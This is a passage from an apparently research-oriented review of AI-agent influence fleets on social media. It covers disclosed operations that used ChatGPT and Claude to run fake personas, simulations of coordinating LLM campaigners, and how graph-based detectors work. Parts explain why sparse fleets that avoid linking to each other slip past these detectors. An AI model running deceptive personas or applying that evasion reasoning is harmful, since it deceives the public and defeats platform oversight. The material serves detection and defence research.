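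AI had an even smaller public role in the Russian operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The operators ran a supposed research organisation called the Social Research Center, apparently through a fake persona named Mia Clark. Much of the activity aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

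The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to produce campaign material, although Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) mentions fake leaked documents. Much of what the center published seems to have been original research by local employees, who did not know they were working for Russians.

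A detector for agent fleets would have had few signals to use in this operation, because the employees were real people with their own habits and acquaintances, and they believed in what they were doing. OpenAI learned about the operation because the operators described it in reports they wrote with ChatGPT.

The Iranian operation in the same report was closer to a fleet because it combined fake journalists with mass commenting. It placed almost 100 articles under invented names. When a real outlet accepts a fake journalist's article, the article reaches that outlet's audience, so placing articles takes far fewer accounts than making a post look popular.

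### Reach and persuasion

Campaigns with more accounts did not necessarily reach more people. Investigators often rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six and measures how far a campaign's content spreads beyond its own accounts. Anthropic placed the French and Malaysian networks in Category Two because it had no evidence that their content had reached authentic communities. OpenAI placed the Russian operation, which had one fake researcher and unwitting staff, in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The comparison is only rough because the two companies based their ratings on different evidence.

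Most of the influence content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement, partly because the company stopped several operations before they had built an audience. The material had its widest authentic reach when state media distributed it by radio, satellite and television. Unlike a new network of fake accounts, these outlets already had an audience.

Wide reach would not show that a campaign changed anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that whether they influence public opinion remains uncertain. The Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation gives some reason to doubt that they do, since 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues, who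 cite this result, add that changing votes may not have been the agency's only goal, because it also wanted to spread distrust.

Schroeder and colleagues think that AI could overcome some of the limits of human-run campaigns, and point out that language models have shifted deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies. Participants in those studies had agreed to read what the model wrote, whereas social media users can scroll past it. Schroeder and colleagues also worry that fleets could change people's opinions indirectly, by making it look as if many independent users agree. A fleet could create that impression without any one persona being persuasive.

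Operators' own claims are poor evidence of success, because operators want to impress their customers or their boss. Engagement sellers post "proof" of earlier deliveries for the same reason. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed engagement in the millions for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. The Russian operators told their superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories.

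Some campaigns may not need human readers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and get few visitors. They think the network is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for training language models. Low engagement would not mean that such a campaign had failed.

### A simulated fleet

Researchers who study real campaigns rarely know what the operator told each account. Orlando and colleagues controlled this in their simulation by writing every agent's instructions. Besides the ten campaigners, the simulation contained 40 organic agents with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of the organic agents leaned towards the campaign's views and half against.

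Each of the three versions (goal only, teammates known and joint planning) ran three times for 50 rounds, and the table shows the averages.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Clustering | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – |
| Reciprocity | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |
| Share of reposts that went to teammates' posts | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
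| Share of comments that went to teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| Semantic similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Repost similarity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Density is the share of possible links between campaigners that existed. Two campaigners were linked if one had commented on or reposted the other's posts. Clustering measures how often two agents with a common contact were also linked to each other, and reciprocity measures how often links went both ways. Semantic similarity is how close two texts are in meaning, which a computer measures by comparing numerical representations of them.

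Orlando and colleagues calculated repost similarity by listing the posts each agent had reposted, giving less weight to posts that many agents had reposted, and comparing the lists in pairs. With equal weights, two agents that each reposted ten posts and had three in common would score 0.3.

The campaigners found each other even when nobody told them who their teammates were. In the goal-only version, 82% of their reposts were of other campaigners' posts. Choosing accounts at random would have given about 18%, since only nine of the other 49 agents were campaigners. The hashtag probably helped, because only campaigners knew it at the start.

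Density rose once the campaigners knew their teammates, but joint planning did not increase it further. The agents' explanations suggest why. One wanted to repost a message because it supported a teammate, and another because several teammates had already engaged with it. Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing who is on the team can produce nearly as much coordination as planning together.

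Some of the increase may have come from telling the agents to coordinate, rather than from telling them who their teammates were. Orlando and colleagues write in the main text that the agents received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but according to the appendix, the instructions for the version with known teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination" to the basic ones.

The measures also differ in how much they depend on whether the agents know who their teammates are. In every version, the campaigners' posts were far more similar in meaning than those of organic agents, but this knowledge raised the similarity score by only 0.01. A text detector would have found these campaigners easily, but it could hardly have distinguished an organised team from ten agents with the same assignment. Density changed more, so a graph of who responds to whom would have been more useful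 for making that distinction.

Better coordination brought the campaign somewhat more attention. Organic agents reposted the average campaign post 0.75 times in the goal-only version, 1.02 times when the campaigners knew each other and 1.19 times when they planned together. Comments stayed at about one for every three posts, and the audience did not become more varied. More than 80% of the organic agents who leaned towards the campaign used its hashtag after seeing ten or fewer campaign posts. These results don't settle DiResta's question, because the organic agents were language models too, and an agent can use a hashtag without agreeing with the people who promote it.

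The small population also limits how far the results apply to real platforms. Ten agents can have at most 90 one-way links, so a density of 0.89 means about 80 of them already existed. Joint planning had little room to increase it, as Orlando and colleagues acknowledge. Campaigners also made up a fifth of all accounts, and with feeds of up to 100 posts they must have come across each other constantly. On a platform with millions of users, agents that knew only their goal might never see each other's posts, so a list of teammates would probably make much more difference.

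Orlando and colleagues did not test the changes in density for statistical significance because three runs per version are too few to detect small differences. They did report significant increases in repost similarity, but those tests compared pairs of agents. Pairs in the same run share members, and the agents read many of the same posts, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Computing time may explain the small scale. A round took about an hour, so the nine runs would have needed roughly 450 hours.

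All 50 agents used the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the campaign had a single hashtag. The campaigners had explicit instructions to run a political campaign, so the simulation is a poor guide to agents that begin to cooperate on their own.

The agents also had no reason to hide, because the simulated platform recommended posts and recorded who followed whom but did not suspend suspicious accounts. When the agents planned together, they decided to promote each other's posts and use the same key phrases. This makes sense if the only aim is to spread a hashtag, but on a real platform it would make the accounts easier to find, so agents that could lose their accounts might have chosen differently.

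The simulation is least informative about timing. Every agent acted once per round, and a random number helped determine what it did, so the results can't show whether agents that choose when to post would tend to post at the same time.

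## How the incentives differ and what that does to the traces

An engagement seller is paid to raise a visible count, such as the likes on a post about a blender. The operator of an agent fleet usually wants an effect that no counter shows, such as readers believing that nurses recommend the blender. The two therefore use their accounts differently, and a detector built around the behavior of one may have little to measure in the other.

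The table compares typical cases, and every row has exceptions.

| | Paid engagement network | Agent fleet | Effect on the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A higher visible count | Usually a changed belief or an appearance of agreement | A count requires many accounts on one post. A belief requires text, which leaves wording to compare but fewer shared posts. |
| Control of accounts | Individual owners in an exchange, the seller in a premium service | One operator | Separate owners leave varied habits. A single operator can leave shared creation dates or templates. |
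| Unrelated clients per account | Many | Often one | Many clients leave an odd mix of targets, which a single client removes. |
| Cost per action | Often under a cent | Probably higher | Cheap actions lead to heavy reuse of accounts. Costlier ones leave fewer actions per account. |
| Value of an aged account | Modest | High | A long history removes the signs of a new account, but a bought history may change abruptly. |
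| Tolerance of losses | High | Lower while personas build trust | Sellers leave waves of suspended and replacement accounts. Careful operators avoid the bursts that cause suspensions. |
| Whether members know one another | Usually not | Agents may have a list of teammates | Strangers overlap on other people's posts. Teammates also link to each other. |

### A count or a belief

If a customer buys 1,000 likes, 1,000 accounts have to like the same post. The seller can spread the likes over two weeks but not over different posts, so the order creates an overlap in the engagement graph.

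An operator who wants to change minds has more freedom. A fleet can create the false impression of agreement that Schroeder and colleagues describe by planting its message in many separate communities. One persona could praise the blender in a baking group and another in a forum for nurses, and the two might never touch the same post. An investigator would have to compare what they wrote to see that they were making the same point.

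The need for an audience limits how quiet a fleet can be. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen et al., 2026) simulated discussions among 200 language-model agents that stood in for people, with opinions based on those of real Reddit users, then added AI agents that always argued against the majority. In discussions about abortion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40 did. With 80, the share of the population taking the "against" position ended at 20.0%, compared with 7.5% in a run without them. When the 80 agents posted only every eighth round, the outcome was close to the run without them. If real audiences respond similarly, an operator who makes the agents post rarely to avoid detection also gives up much of their influence.

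High visibility can make up for a small number of agents. In another test, He and colleagues put one AI agent among 50 simulated people. The "against" share was 10.4% when nobody saw the agent's posts and 42.9% when everybody did. An operator might buy that visibility from an engagement seller, and the fleet's few persuasive posts would then get engagement from the same accounts that fill other paid orders.

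These thresholds probably don't carry over to real platforms, since the audience members were language models and the results varied by topic. The same 80 agents increased the share of the population on the "against" side by 33 percentage points for capitalism, but by only half a point for feminism.

### Clients, costs and losses

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues paid €121 for 17,442 comments on advertisements, or about 0.7 cents per comment. A seller can hardly reserve an account for one customer at that price, so the same accounts serve many customers and their histories fill up with unrelated activity.

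NATO StratCom COE, the Riga centre that published this test, saw the result in an earlier experiment. It estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement was commercial, yet four in five accounts used for manipulation on Facebook had also engaged with political content. The centre found purchased engagement on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages. If hundreds of accounts like the same shoe shop, president and cryptocurrency, a common supplier is a better explanation than shared taste, even though one person may well like both a shoe shop and a president.

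A single customer sees little of this pattern. In the 2025 test, the average account supplied between two and three likes, comments or shares. But the platform can also see what the accounts did for other customers.

A fleet with one operator and one goal doesn't produce such a mix of unrelated targets. A fake persona, such as a nurse called Marta, can post about bread and night shifts and occasionally promote a blender, and her interests will look more coherent than those of a real person who trades likes. A detector that looks for accounts with the same unrelated targets would lose its main signal.

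Each of Marta's actions probably costs more than a purchased like, because a language model has to choose it. The content is cheap, though, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues calculate that €10 pays for thousands of AI-generated images. Her history may be worth more than any single post, since readers trust her review partly because she has been talking about baking for a year.

Sellers of established accounts already charge extra for a real audience. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 listings on Fameswap, a marketplace for social media accounts. In some categories, the median asking price per 1,000 YouTube subscribers was well above the $16.52 that earlier research had found for fake ones. But asking prices are a weak guide to what buyers pay. The listings totaled $366.7 million, while sales with a disclosed amount totaled only $1.16 million.

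An operator who buys an old account avoids a suspiciously recent creation date but inherits the previous owner's posting history. If an account posts about football in Portuguese for six years and then starts posting in English as a nurse, the change is itself a trace. An operator who builds the history from scratch avoids that break but has to wait for the account to age.

Engagement sellers can tolerate losing accounts. Five weeks after the purchases in the 2025 test, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts involved, up from about 13% in 2024. But much of the engagement remained after the accounts were gone, and the sellers could get new accounts cheaply. Marta is harder to replace because her operator would also lose her followers and her year of baking posts. The operator therefore has more reason to avoid bursts of activity and copied text.

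This caution may not last for the whole campaign. When He and colleagues removed their 80 agents after 10 of the 50 rounds, about one percentage point of the shift on abortion remained at the end, compared with 5.5 points when they removed them after 30 rounds. They describe the second result as equivalent to leaving the agents in place throughout, but their main experiment on the same topic produced a shift of 12.5 points, so it is unclear how much of the effect lasts. If some of it does, an operator could delete the fleet once opinions have shifted, and an investigator who arrived late would find no accounts to examine.

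Other operators may not mind getting caught. Schroeder and colleagues point out that exposure can serve an operator who wants to spread distrust, because people who learn about one fake crowd may start to doubt real ones. Such an operator has little reason to build careful personas, so the fleet could be as easy to find as a like farm.

### Strangers and teammates

Members of a credit-based exchange choose posts from a list and needn't know who else is using it. Dutta and Chakraborty call this individual collusion, in which people act independently under the guidance of a central service. They contrast it with group collusion, in which accounts work as a group, although the members may not know each other if an agency hired them separately. Strangers in an exchange will engage with the same posts by other people, but they have no particular reason to reply to one another.

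Agents with a list of their teammates have a reason to link to each other, and in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues they did so more densely once they had the list. An operator who wants the personas to look independent should want to prevent this. Anthropic linked a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and found internal documents that called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset".

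There is some evidence that operators now avoid links between their own accounts. In Cyabra's analysis for the publication by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, older bots formed a large cluster and connected almost only with each other. Newer fake accounts interacted less among themselves and more with real users. Cyabra used its own software, so the contrast may partly reflect what that software is designed to detect.

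The newer accounts still left some traces. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and classed 22% as fake. The fake profiles varied their style, but their timing was coordinated.

### A worked example of overlap

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an exchange lists 2,000 posts and each of 200 members reposts 100 of them at random. Each member reposts 5% of the list, so two members will, on average, have reposted five of the same posts.

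Now suppose that a fleet of 200 agents promotes ten posts, and 40 randomly chosen agents repost each one. The chance that a given agent reposts a given post is 40/200, and the chance that a given teammate is among the other 39 is 39/199. Over ten posts, a pair therefore shares

10 × (40/200) × (39/199) ≈ 0.39 posts.

| | Exchange | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 200 | 200 |
| Reposts per account | 100 | 2 on average |
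| Posts shared by an average pair | 5 | 0.39 |
| Pairs that share at least three posts | 89% | 0.6% |
| Shared pairs in total | 99,500 | 7,800 |

If the investigator links accounts that share at least three posts, nearly the whole exchange appears in the coordination graph. But the fleet almost disappears from it, because only about 117 of its 19,900 pairs of accounts reach that cut-off and two thirds of the pairs share no posts.

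The last row counts how often two accounts reposted the same post, so a pair that shares two posts counts twice. Forty accounts repost each of the fleet's ten posts, which gives 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs per post and 7,800 in total. If 200 unconnected accounts each reposted two posts at random from 10,000 equally popular ones, they would produce about eight shared pairs in total. The fleet has almost 1,000 times as many shared pairs as chance would give, so a test on the whole group can find a fleet that a test on pairs misses.

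The exchange is easier to find mainly because its members are so active. If each member reposted only two posts from the list, an average pair would share 0.002 posts, for a total of about 40 across all pairs. So a casual member of an exchange can be harder to detect than an agent. The example also assumes that all members choose from the same list, but on a real exchange the list changes, so members active in different months would share fewer posts.

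The group test also has a serious weakness. If 200 fans of the blender each reposted two of the same ten posts about it, they would produce 7,960 shared pairs, slightly more than the fleet. The test would correctly show that the fans did not choose posts at random from the whole platform, but their interest in blenders would explain that just as well as an operator would.

The investigator also needs to know which 200 accounts to test. On a platform with millions of users, 400 reposts are easy to overlook. And if the investigator picks the accounts because they reposted the same ten posts, a high count is inevitable and proves nothing.

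### Fleets for hire

An operator can rent a fleet to several clients, which makes the fleet more like an engagement service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation with more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the client's interests. The clients were in several countries and had different political aims.

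If the accounts in a rented fleet promoted a politician in one country and an energy company in another, they would again show the odd mix of targets that detectors of paid engagement look for. But a persona with firm political views is harder to share between clients than an account that only supplies likes. The operation gave its personas distinct political alignments and kept separate narratives for each client, so many accounts may have worked for only one. It was also much more like a fleet than a market in that it aimed for lasting engagement with moderate views instead of viral posts, and its accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones.

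Campaigns that a rented fleet runs for different clients may share the operator's methods even if they share no accounts. Anthropic found an operator in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops, and in one promotion every fifth post contained a link. An investigator who compared only the topics would see no connection between the minister and the shops. If links were spaced the same way in both campaigns, that pattern might reveal the connection.

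The French agency LKM is a similar case. Its websites shared hosting and were registered in the same period, but it changed its political position according to who was paying, so a detector that groups accounts by opinion would split the operation into several unrelated campaigns.

Personas that run on one model may share favourite phrases or ways of building an argument, a likeness not found among the human members of a repost exchange, who each write in their own way. It is uncertain how strong this effect is in real fleets. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, a shared task seems to have mattered more than a shared model, since every agent used the same model but the campaigners' posts were much more alike than the other agents' posts.

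The boundary can also blur when software hires people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined bounties, or paid offers for small tasks, and found five that were attempts to manipulate social media. Three came from an account connected through MCP, a standard that lets AI models use outside services, and offered automated giveaways to people who followed and commented. In such a case, the operator may be an AI agent, but the accounts belong to real people with real habits. A bot detector would have no automated accounts to find, but a detector of collusive accounts might work about as well as it does on an exchange.

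### Why labels are harder to get

Researchers can copy an exchange's request list, but a fleet's operator sends instructions privately, so there is usually no public list to scrape. This makes it much harder to train or test a fleet detector. Dutta and Chakraborty list 18 public datasets of collusive activity, several of which researchers built from what the services displayed. One contains 4,732 collusive users from just two services.

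Even these datasets contain little information about the accounts that most resemble a fleet. Dutta and Chakraborty distinguish ordinary participants from "core users", fake accounts that the service itself controls. They knew of no study that had tried to detect core users, and they suggest that the lack of reliable labels may be one reason. A detector trained on request lists learns how customers behave, which may not help it identify accounts under central control.

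For fleets, the nearest equivalent to a request list is the disclosures AI companies publish after banning an operator. Anthropic released a sample of the French network's websites with their matching X accounts, and listed fake accounts from the Malaysian platform. Unlike labels from decoys, these disclosures can show who controls the accounts. Anthropic tied the French websites to a single operator through a shared technical identifier.

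The sample is still biased because it contains only operators who used that company's model and got caught. A detector that finds all of them could miss more careful operators. The lists may also mix different kinds of automation, since it is unclear whether a model chose what the French network's commenting accounts did. A researcher who labelled all these accounts as AI agents might end up with a detector that finds cheap websites and AI-made profile pictures rather than agents.

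Fleets for hire may offer another source of known fleet accounts. A researcher could order a harmless campaign from one and record which accounts took part, much as De Cristofaro and colleagues did with likes for an empty Facebook page. This would be harder to do responsibly, because the researcher would be paying for personas that talk to real people, whereas likes on an empty page deceive hardly anyone.

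Bounties are easier to study because the person or agent who offers one has to describe the task to potential workers. They show who asked for engagement, but only partly who supplied it. A researcher for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* applied for a bounty, followed the Instagram page it named and sent a screenshot as proof. Nobody accepted the application or paid, but the page still gained a follower that a list of paid workers would not have included.

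Researchers can plant a simulated campaign among real posts, which gives them perfect labels for the accounts they invented. But the campaign is only as realistic as their idea of what an operator would do.

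## Detection from the graph of who engages with what

An investigator who already suspects 200 accounts can count the posts they have in common, but finding those accounts among millions is harder. Researchers have searched engagement graphs for unusually dense areas, looked for clusters in coordination graphs, and trained models on accounts they already knew to be collusive or automated.

### Dense blocks

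A thousand purchased likes on one post don't stand out in a graph, because popular posts get a thousand likes too. But a seller uses the same accounts for many customers, so a large set of accounts ends up linked to a large set of posts. This is called a dense block. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, describe an algorithm that looks for the group of accounts and posts with the highest score:

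score = total weight of the links inside the group ÷ number of accounts and posts in the group

In the simplest version, every link has a weight of one. Dividing instead by the number of possible links would give a perfect score to a single account that liked a single post. Without division, the whole platform would always get the highest score.

Checking every possible group would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and removes one account or post at a time, always the one whose links have the least total weight. After each removal, it calculates the score of the remaining group, and at the end it returns the group that scored highest.

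The six accounts from the first worked example illustrate this. Fleet accounts A and B each liked posts 1 to 4, and fleet account C liked posts 1, 2, 5 and 6. Among the organic accounts, the fan, D, liked posts 1 to 3, E liked posts 4 and 7, and F liked only post 8.

| Removed at this stage | Links left | Accounts and posts left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 14 | 1.29 |
| F and post 8 | 17 | 12 | 1.42 |
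| E and post 7 | 15 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Posts 5 and 6 | 13 | 8 | 1.63 |
| C | 11 | 7 | 1.57 |

The score peaks when accounts A to D and posts 1 to 4 remain. FRAUDAR would still flag the fan, but it would also flag the whole fleet, including C, which the investigator missed by linking only accounts that shared at least three posts.

This step-by-step search can miss the best group, but Hooi and colleagues prove that its result scores at least half as high as the best group. If FRAUDAR returns a group with a score of 12, no group in the graph can score more than 24.

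The recommended version gives less weight to links to popular targets. A link to a target with d links in total gets a weight of 1/log(d + 5). With natural logarithms, a like on a post with ten likes has a weight of 0.37, and a like on a post with 100,000 likes has a weight of 0.09.

The weight depends on how popular the target is, not on how active the account is, so an account can't lower the block's score by also liking ordinary posts. This helps in detecting collusive accounts, whose owners like many things for their own reasons.

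Hooi and colleagues tested this by planting 200 fake reviewers and 200 fake products in a sample of Amazon reviews. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 once the fake reviewers had reviewed at least 4% of the fake products, even when those reviewers also reviewed ordinary products or used accounts that had belonged to real users. Detection was fairly easy because the real reviews were sparse. A block with 4% of its possible links has an unweighted score of 4, while the sample of real reviews as a whole scored about 0.6.

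Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on real Twitter data from 2009, which covered 1.47 billion follows among 41.7 million users. It found a block in which 4,031 accounts followed 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links present. The researchers then labelled a random sample of these accounts by their profiles and tweets, without knowing which accounts the algorithm had flagged. They classed 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled followees as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of unflagged accounts in general.

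Many of the flagged accounts had advertised a follower service. Among the sampled followers, 41% had tweeted a link to TweepMe or TweeterGetter, while accounts in the comparison groups very rarely did. The rest may have been innocent, or may have used the services without advertising them.

Companies still have uses for this type of detector. *Dupin* (2025) describes a faster version for very large graphs, developed with Grab, a Southeast Asian technology company, to find fraud on its payment and food delivery platform.

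### How dense a fleet would be

In the invented overlap example, the 200 members of an exchange each reposted 100 of 2,000 listed posts, while a fleet of 200 agents made 400 reposts of ten posts. The table adds an exchange with 500 members who behave the same way.

| | Exchange, 200 members | Exchange, 500 members | Fleet, 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 20,000 | 50,000 | 400 |
| Accounts and posts | 2,200 | 2,500 | 210 |
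| Unweighted score | 9.1 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Score with popular posts discounted | 3.4 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of possible links present | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Ordinary group with a higher unweighted score | 19 people who all reposted the same 19 posts | 41 people who all reposted the same 41 posts | 4 people who all reposted the same 4 posts |

The fleet has a larger share of its possible links than either exchange, but its score is much lower because each agent makes so few reposts. Adding agents barely raises the score. If 2,000 agents each reposted two of the ten posts, the score would be 4,000/2,010, or 1.99. It would stay below two, the number of reposts per agent, however large the fleet grew.

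*Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports a similar campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that used 3 million fake accounts to follow only 20 customers. Even if every account had followed all 20, the campaign's unweighted score would have been just under 20, no higher than that of the exchange with 500 members.

FRAUDAR returns the densest group it finds, so it can miss a fleet when an ordinary group is much denser. Four friends who all reposted the same four posts would score 16/8, or 2, which is higher than the fleet's score. Discounting popular posts worsens the fleet's ranking. If nobody else reposted the friends' four posts, their discounted score would be 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the fleet.

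The graphs that Hooi and colleagues used give an idea of how dense real backgrounds are. Their full Amazon dataset has about 1.0 links per node, TripAdvisor 1.1, the review site Epinions 3.2 and a set of Wikipedia votes 6.4. The densest group in a graph is always at least as dense as the whole graph. A fleet with a score of 1.9 would be sparser than the Epinions and Wikipedia graphs as a whole. The exchanges would be denser than any of the four graphs as a whole, but a particularly dense ordinary group could still hide them.

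An investigator can reduce the background by looking only at one topic or one week. This removes the four friends, unless they are talking about blenders, but not the blender's fans. If 200 fans each reposted two of the same ten posts, they would have exactly the same score as the fleet.

Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on fake reviewers and purchased followers. A test on a known agent fleet would be better evidence than this arithmetic, but the arithmetic does suggest which fleets to test first. A fleet whose agents each promote hundreds of the same posts should be about as visible as an exchange, while one whose agents each promote only two should be less visible.

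### Clusters of similar accounts

A coordination graph compares accounts in pairs, so a small group can stand out even if its members promoted only a few posts. Pacheco and colleagues used one to study tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war that disinformation campaigns had targeted. They worked through these steps:

1. They guessed that coordinated accounts would retweet many of the same tweets.
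2. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets, since a small overlap between two such accounts could easily be a coincidence.
3. They listed the tweets that each remaining account had retweeted, giving popular tweets less weight.
4. They calculated how similar the lists of each pair of accounts were.
5. They kept the strongest 0.5% of the links between accounts, and treated accounts that were still connected as a group.

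The third step uses a standard weighting called TF-IDF. In a common version, the weight is the number of times the account shared the item, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a post that an account shared once gets a weight of 5.5 if 40 accounts shared it, and 0.7 if half of them did.

The similarity in the fourth step is the cosine similarity:

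similarity of accounts u and v = Σ (weight of post for u × weight of post for v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The sum covers all posts, and an account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If all posts have equal weight and two accounts have reposted the same number, the similarity is the share of each account's reposted posts that the other also reposted.

This measure can reverse the ranking of the exchange and the fleet. Two exchange members have on average five of their 100 reposts in common, which gives a similarity of 0.05. Two agents with two reposts each and one in common have a similarity of 0.5, but the second step would remove accounts with so few reposts. If each agent also reposted eight unrelated posts, both would pass that filter, but their similarity would fall to 0.1. With 98 unrelated reposts each, it would be 0.01. Ordinary activity therefore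 weakens this signal but leaves FRAUDAR's score unchanged.

The White Helmets data contained 11,669 accounts. Among the groups that Pacheco and colleagues found, one retweeted messages in favour of the organisation and another retweeted messages against it. When they checked the flagged accounts by hand, precision was high regardless of the minimum number of retweets.

Keeping the strongest 0.5% of links means some will always remain, even where nobody is coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting the groups by hand, and they left a formal test against chance to future work.

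They also checked whether a bot detector would have found the same accounts. They had bot scores for three of their five case studies, and in two of these most of the coordinated accounts looked human. A fleet whose accounts each pass as human could still show up in such a graph.

### Traces other than reposts

The same steps can be applied to other things that accounts have in common, and some may work better than reposts for detecting fleets. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues anticipated that an operator might use a language model to paraphrase messages. They guessed that the paraphrases would still contain the same hashtags, so they looked for accounts that used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day.

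They found 1,809 such accounts in tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted in favour of gun control through an application called Backfire Trump. People may well have signed up for this application because they agreed with it, which would make their accounts coordinated but authentic.

Shared account names can connect accounts that disagree in public. When a Twitter user changes their account name, or handle, another account can take the old one. Pacheco and colleagues found six accounts that passed seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts seemed to be collecting political donations from both sides. As with IntelEye's accounts, grouping by opinion would have separated them.

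A platform with a graph of suspicious accounts may want to know how many operators are behind them. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) tries to answer this for fake reviews in Google's app store. Its algorithm links accounts that have reviewed the same apps, then cuts the graph in two where the links across the cut are weakest. It keeps cutting the resulting pieces as long as a piece is not already very dense and both of its parts would be denser than the piece itself. Each remaining piece may belong to a different paid worker.

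This method's task is closer than FRAUDAR's to finding one operator's fleet, because it tries to group accounts by who controls them. But it starts from accounts that have probably committed fraud. If an investigator applied it to everyone who discussed blenders, a group it found could just as easily be friends as one operator's accounts.

### Like farms that imitated ordinary users

*Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* compared accounts from paid networks, including some that spread their likes over popular pages, with a random sample of Facebook users. It used a clustering algorithm, similar to detectors that Facebook had used, that divides accounts and pages into two groups according to who likes what. The study ran the algorithm separately for each order of likes and excluded accounts with fewer than ten page likes.

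| Order | Farm accounts found | Farm accounts missed | Ordinary users wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthenticLikes, US | 681 | 4 | 9 | 98% |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | 448 | 1 | 53 | 89% |
| SocialFormula, US | 428 | 1 | 67 | 86% |
| SocialFormula, worldwide | 431 | 2 | 48 | 90% |
| MammothSocials, US | 201 | 2 | 22 | 90% |
| BoostLikes, US | 523 | 0 | 588 | 47% |

The algorithm caught almost all the farm accounts, but for BoostLikes it also flagged 588 of 606 ordinary users, a false positive rate of 97%. BoostLikes accounts had liked popular pages, such as those for "Fast & Furious" and "SpongeBob SquarePants", which millions of ordinary users also liked. Discounting popular pages, as FRAUDAR does, might have helped.

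A classifier based on the accounts' timeline posts worked better, with precision above 99% and recall of 93%. Farm accounts tended to share other people's content more often and to write shorter posts with a poorer vocabulary. An agent fleet that uses a good language model would probably not have these traits.

The BoostLikes accounts were easier to recognise from their friendships than from their likes. The 621 accounts that delivered BoostLikes' likes had 540 visible friendships with each other, compared with 64 among the 1,597 AuthenticLikes accounts, even though many users kept their friend lists private. Whether real or fake, the BoostLikes accounts formed a dense network that was not visible in the graph of likes.

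### Classifiers for collusive accounts

Researchers who have labelled accounts can train a model to find which signals matter. For their 2018 study of retweet exchanges, Dutta and colleagues trained a classifier on 743 customers of the exchanges and an equal number of the academics in their comparison group. It used 64 features of each account, such as its age, follower count and how regularly it retweeted on each day of the week.

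The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.87, averaged over the two classes. A bot detector scored 0.76 on the same accounts and a fake-account detector scored 0.69. The paper gives two different scores, 0.75 and 0.57, for a method that looks for synchronised retweeting.

Although most collusive users seem to be human, the most useful of the 64 features was the account's bot-detector score, which alone gave an F1 of 0.75. People who retweet strangers for credits may act enough like bots to raise the score, so a high score doesn't prove that an account is a bot.

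None of the 64 features described the structure of the graph around an account. Dutta and colleagues left this out because collecting every account's contacts takes too long for a real-time tool. In *Analyzing and detecting collusive users involved in blackmarket retweeting activities* (2020), Arora, Dutta and colleagues studied such accounts again and added the networks of who retweeted, quoted and followed whom.

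On the new data, the 64 features alone gave an F1 of 0.76, according to Dutta's account of the study. Adding the accounts' follower network raised it to 0.85, and the best combination, which also used the accounts' tweet text and the accounts they followed, reached 0.87. The study probably overstates these gains somewhat, since it reports the best of many combinations.

The trained model would be hard to apply to a new fleet. It represented each account by a compressed list of its links to the 4,010 accounts in the dataset, and a new fleet may have no links to any of them. The fleet's agents may still follow each other in a distinctive pattern, but a researcher would have to retrain the model to detect it.

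### How CoReRank spreads suspicion

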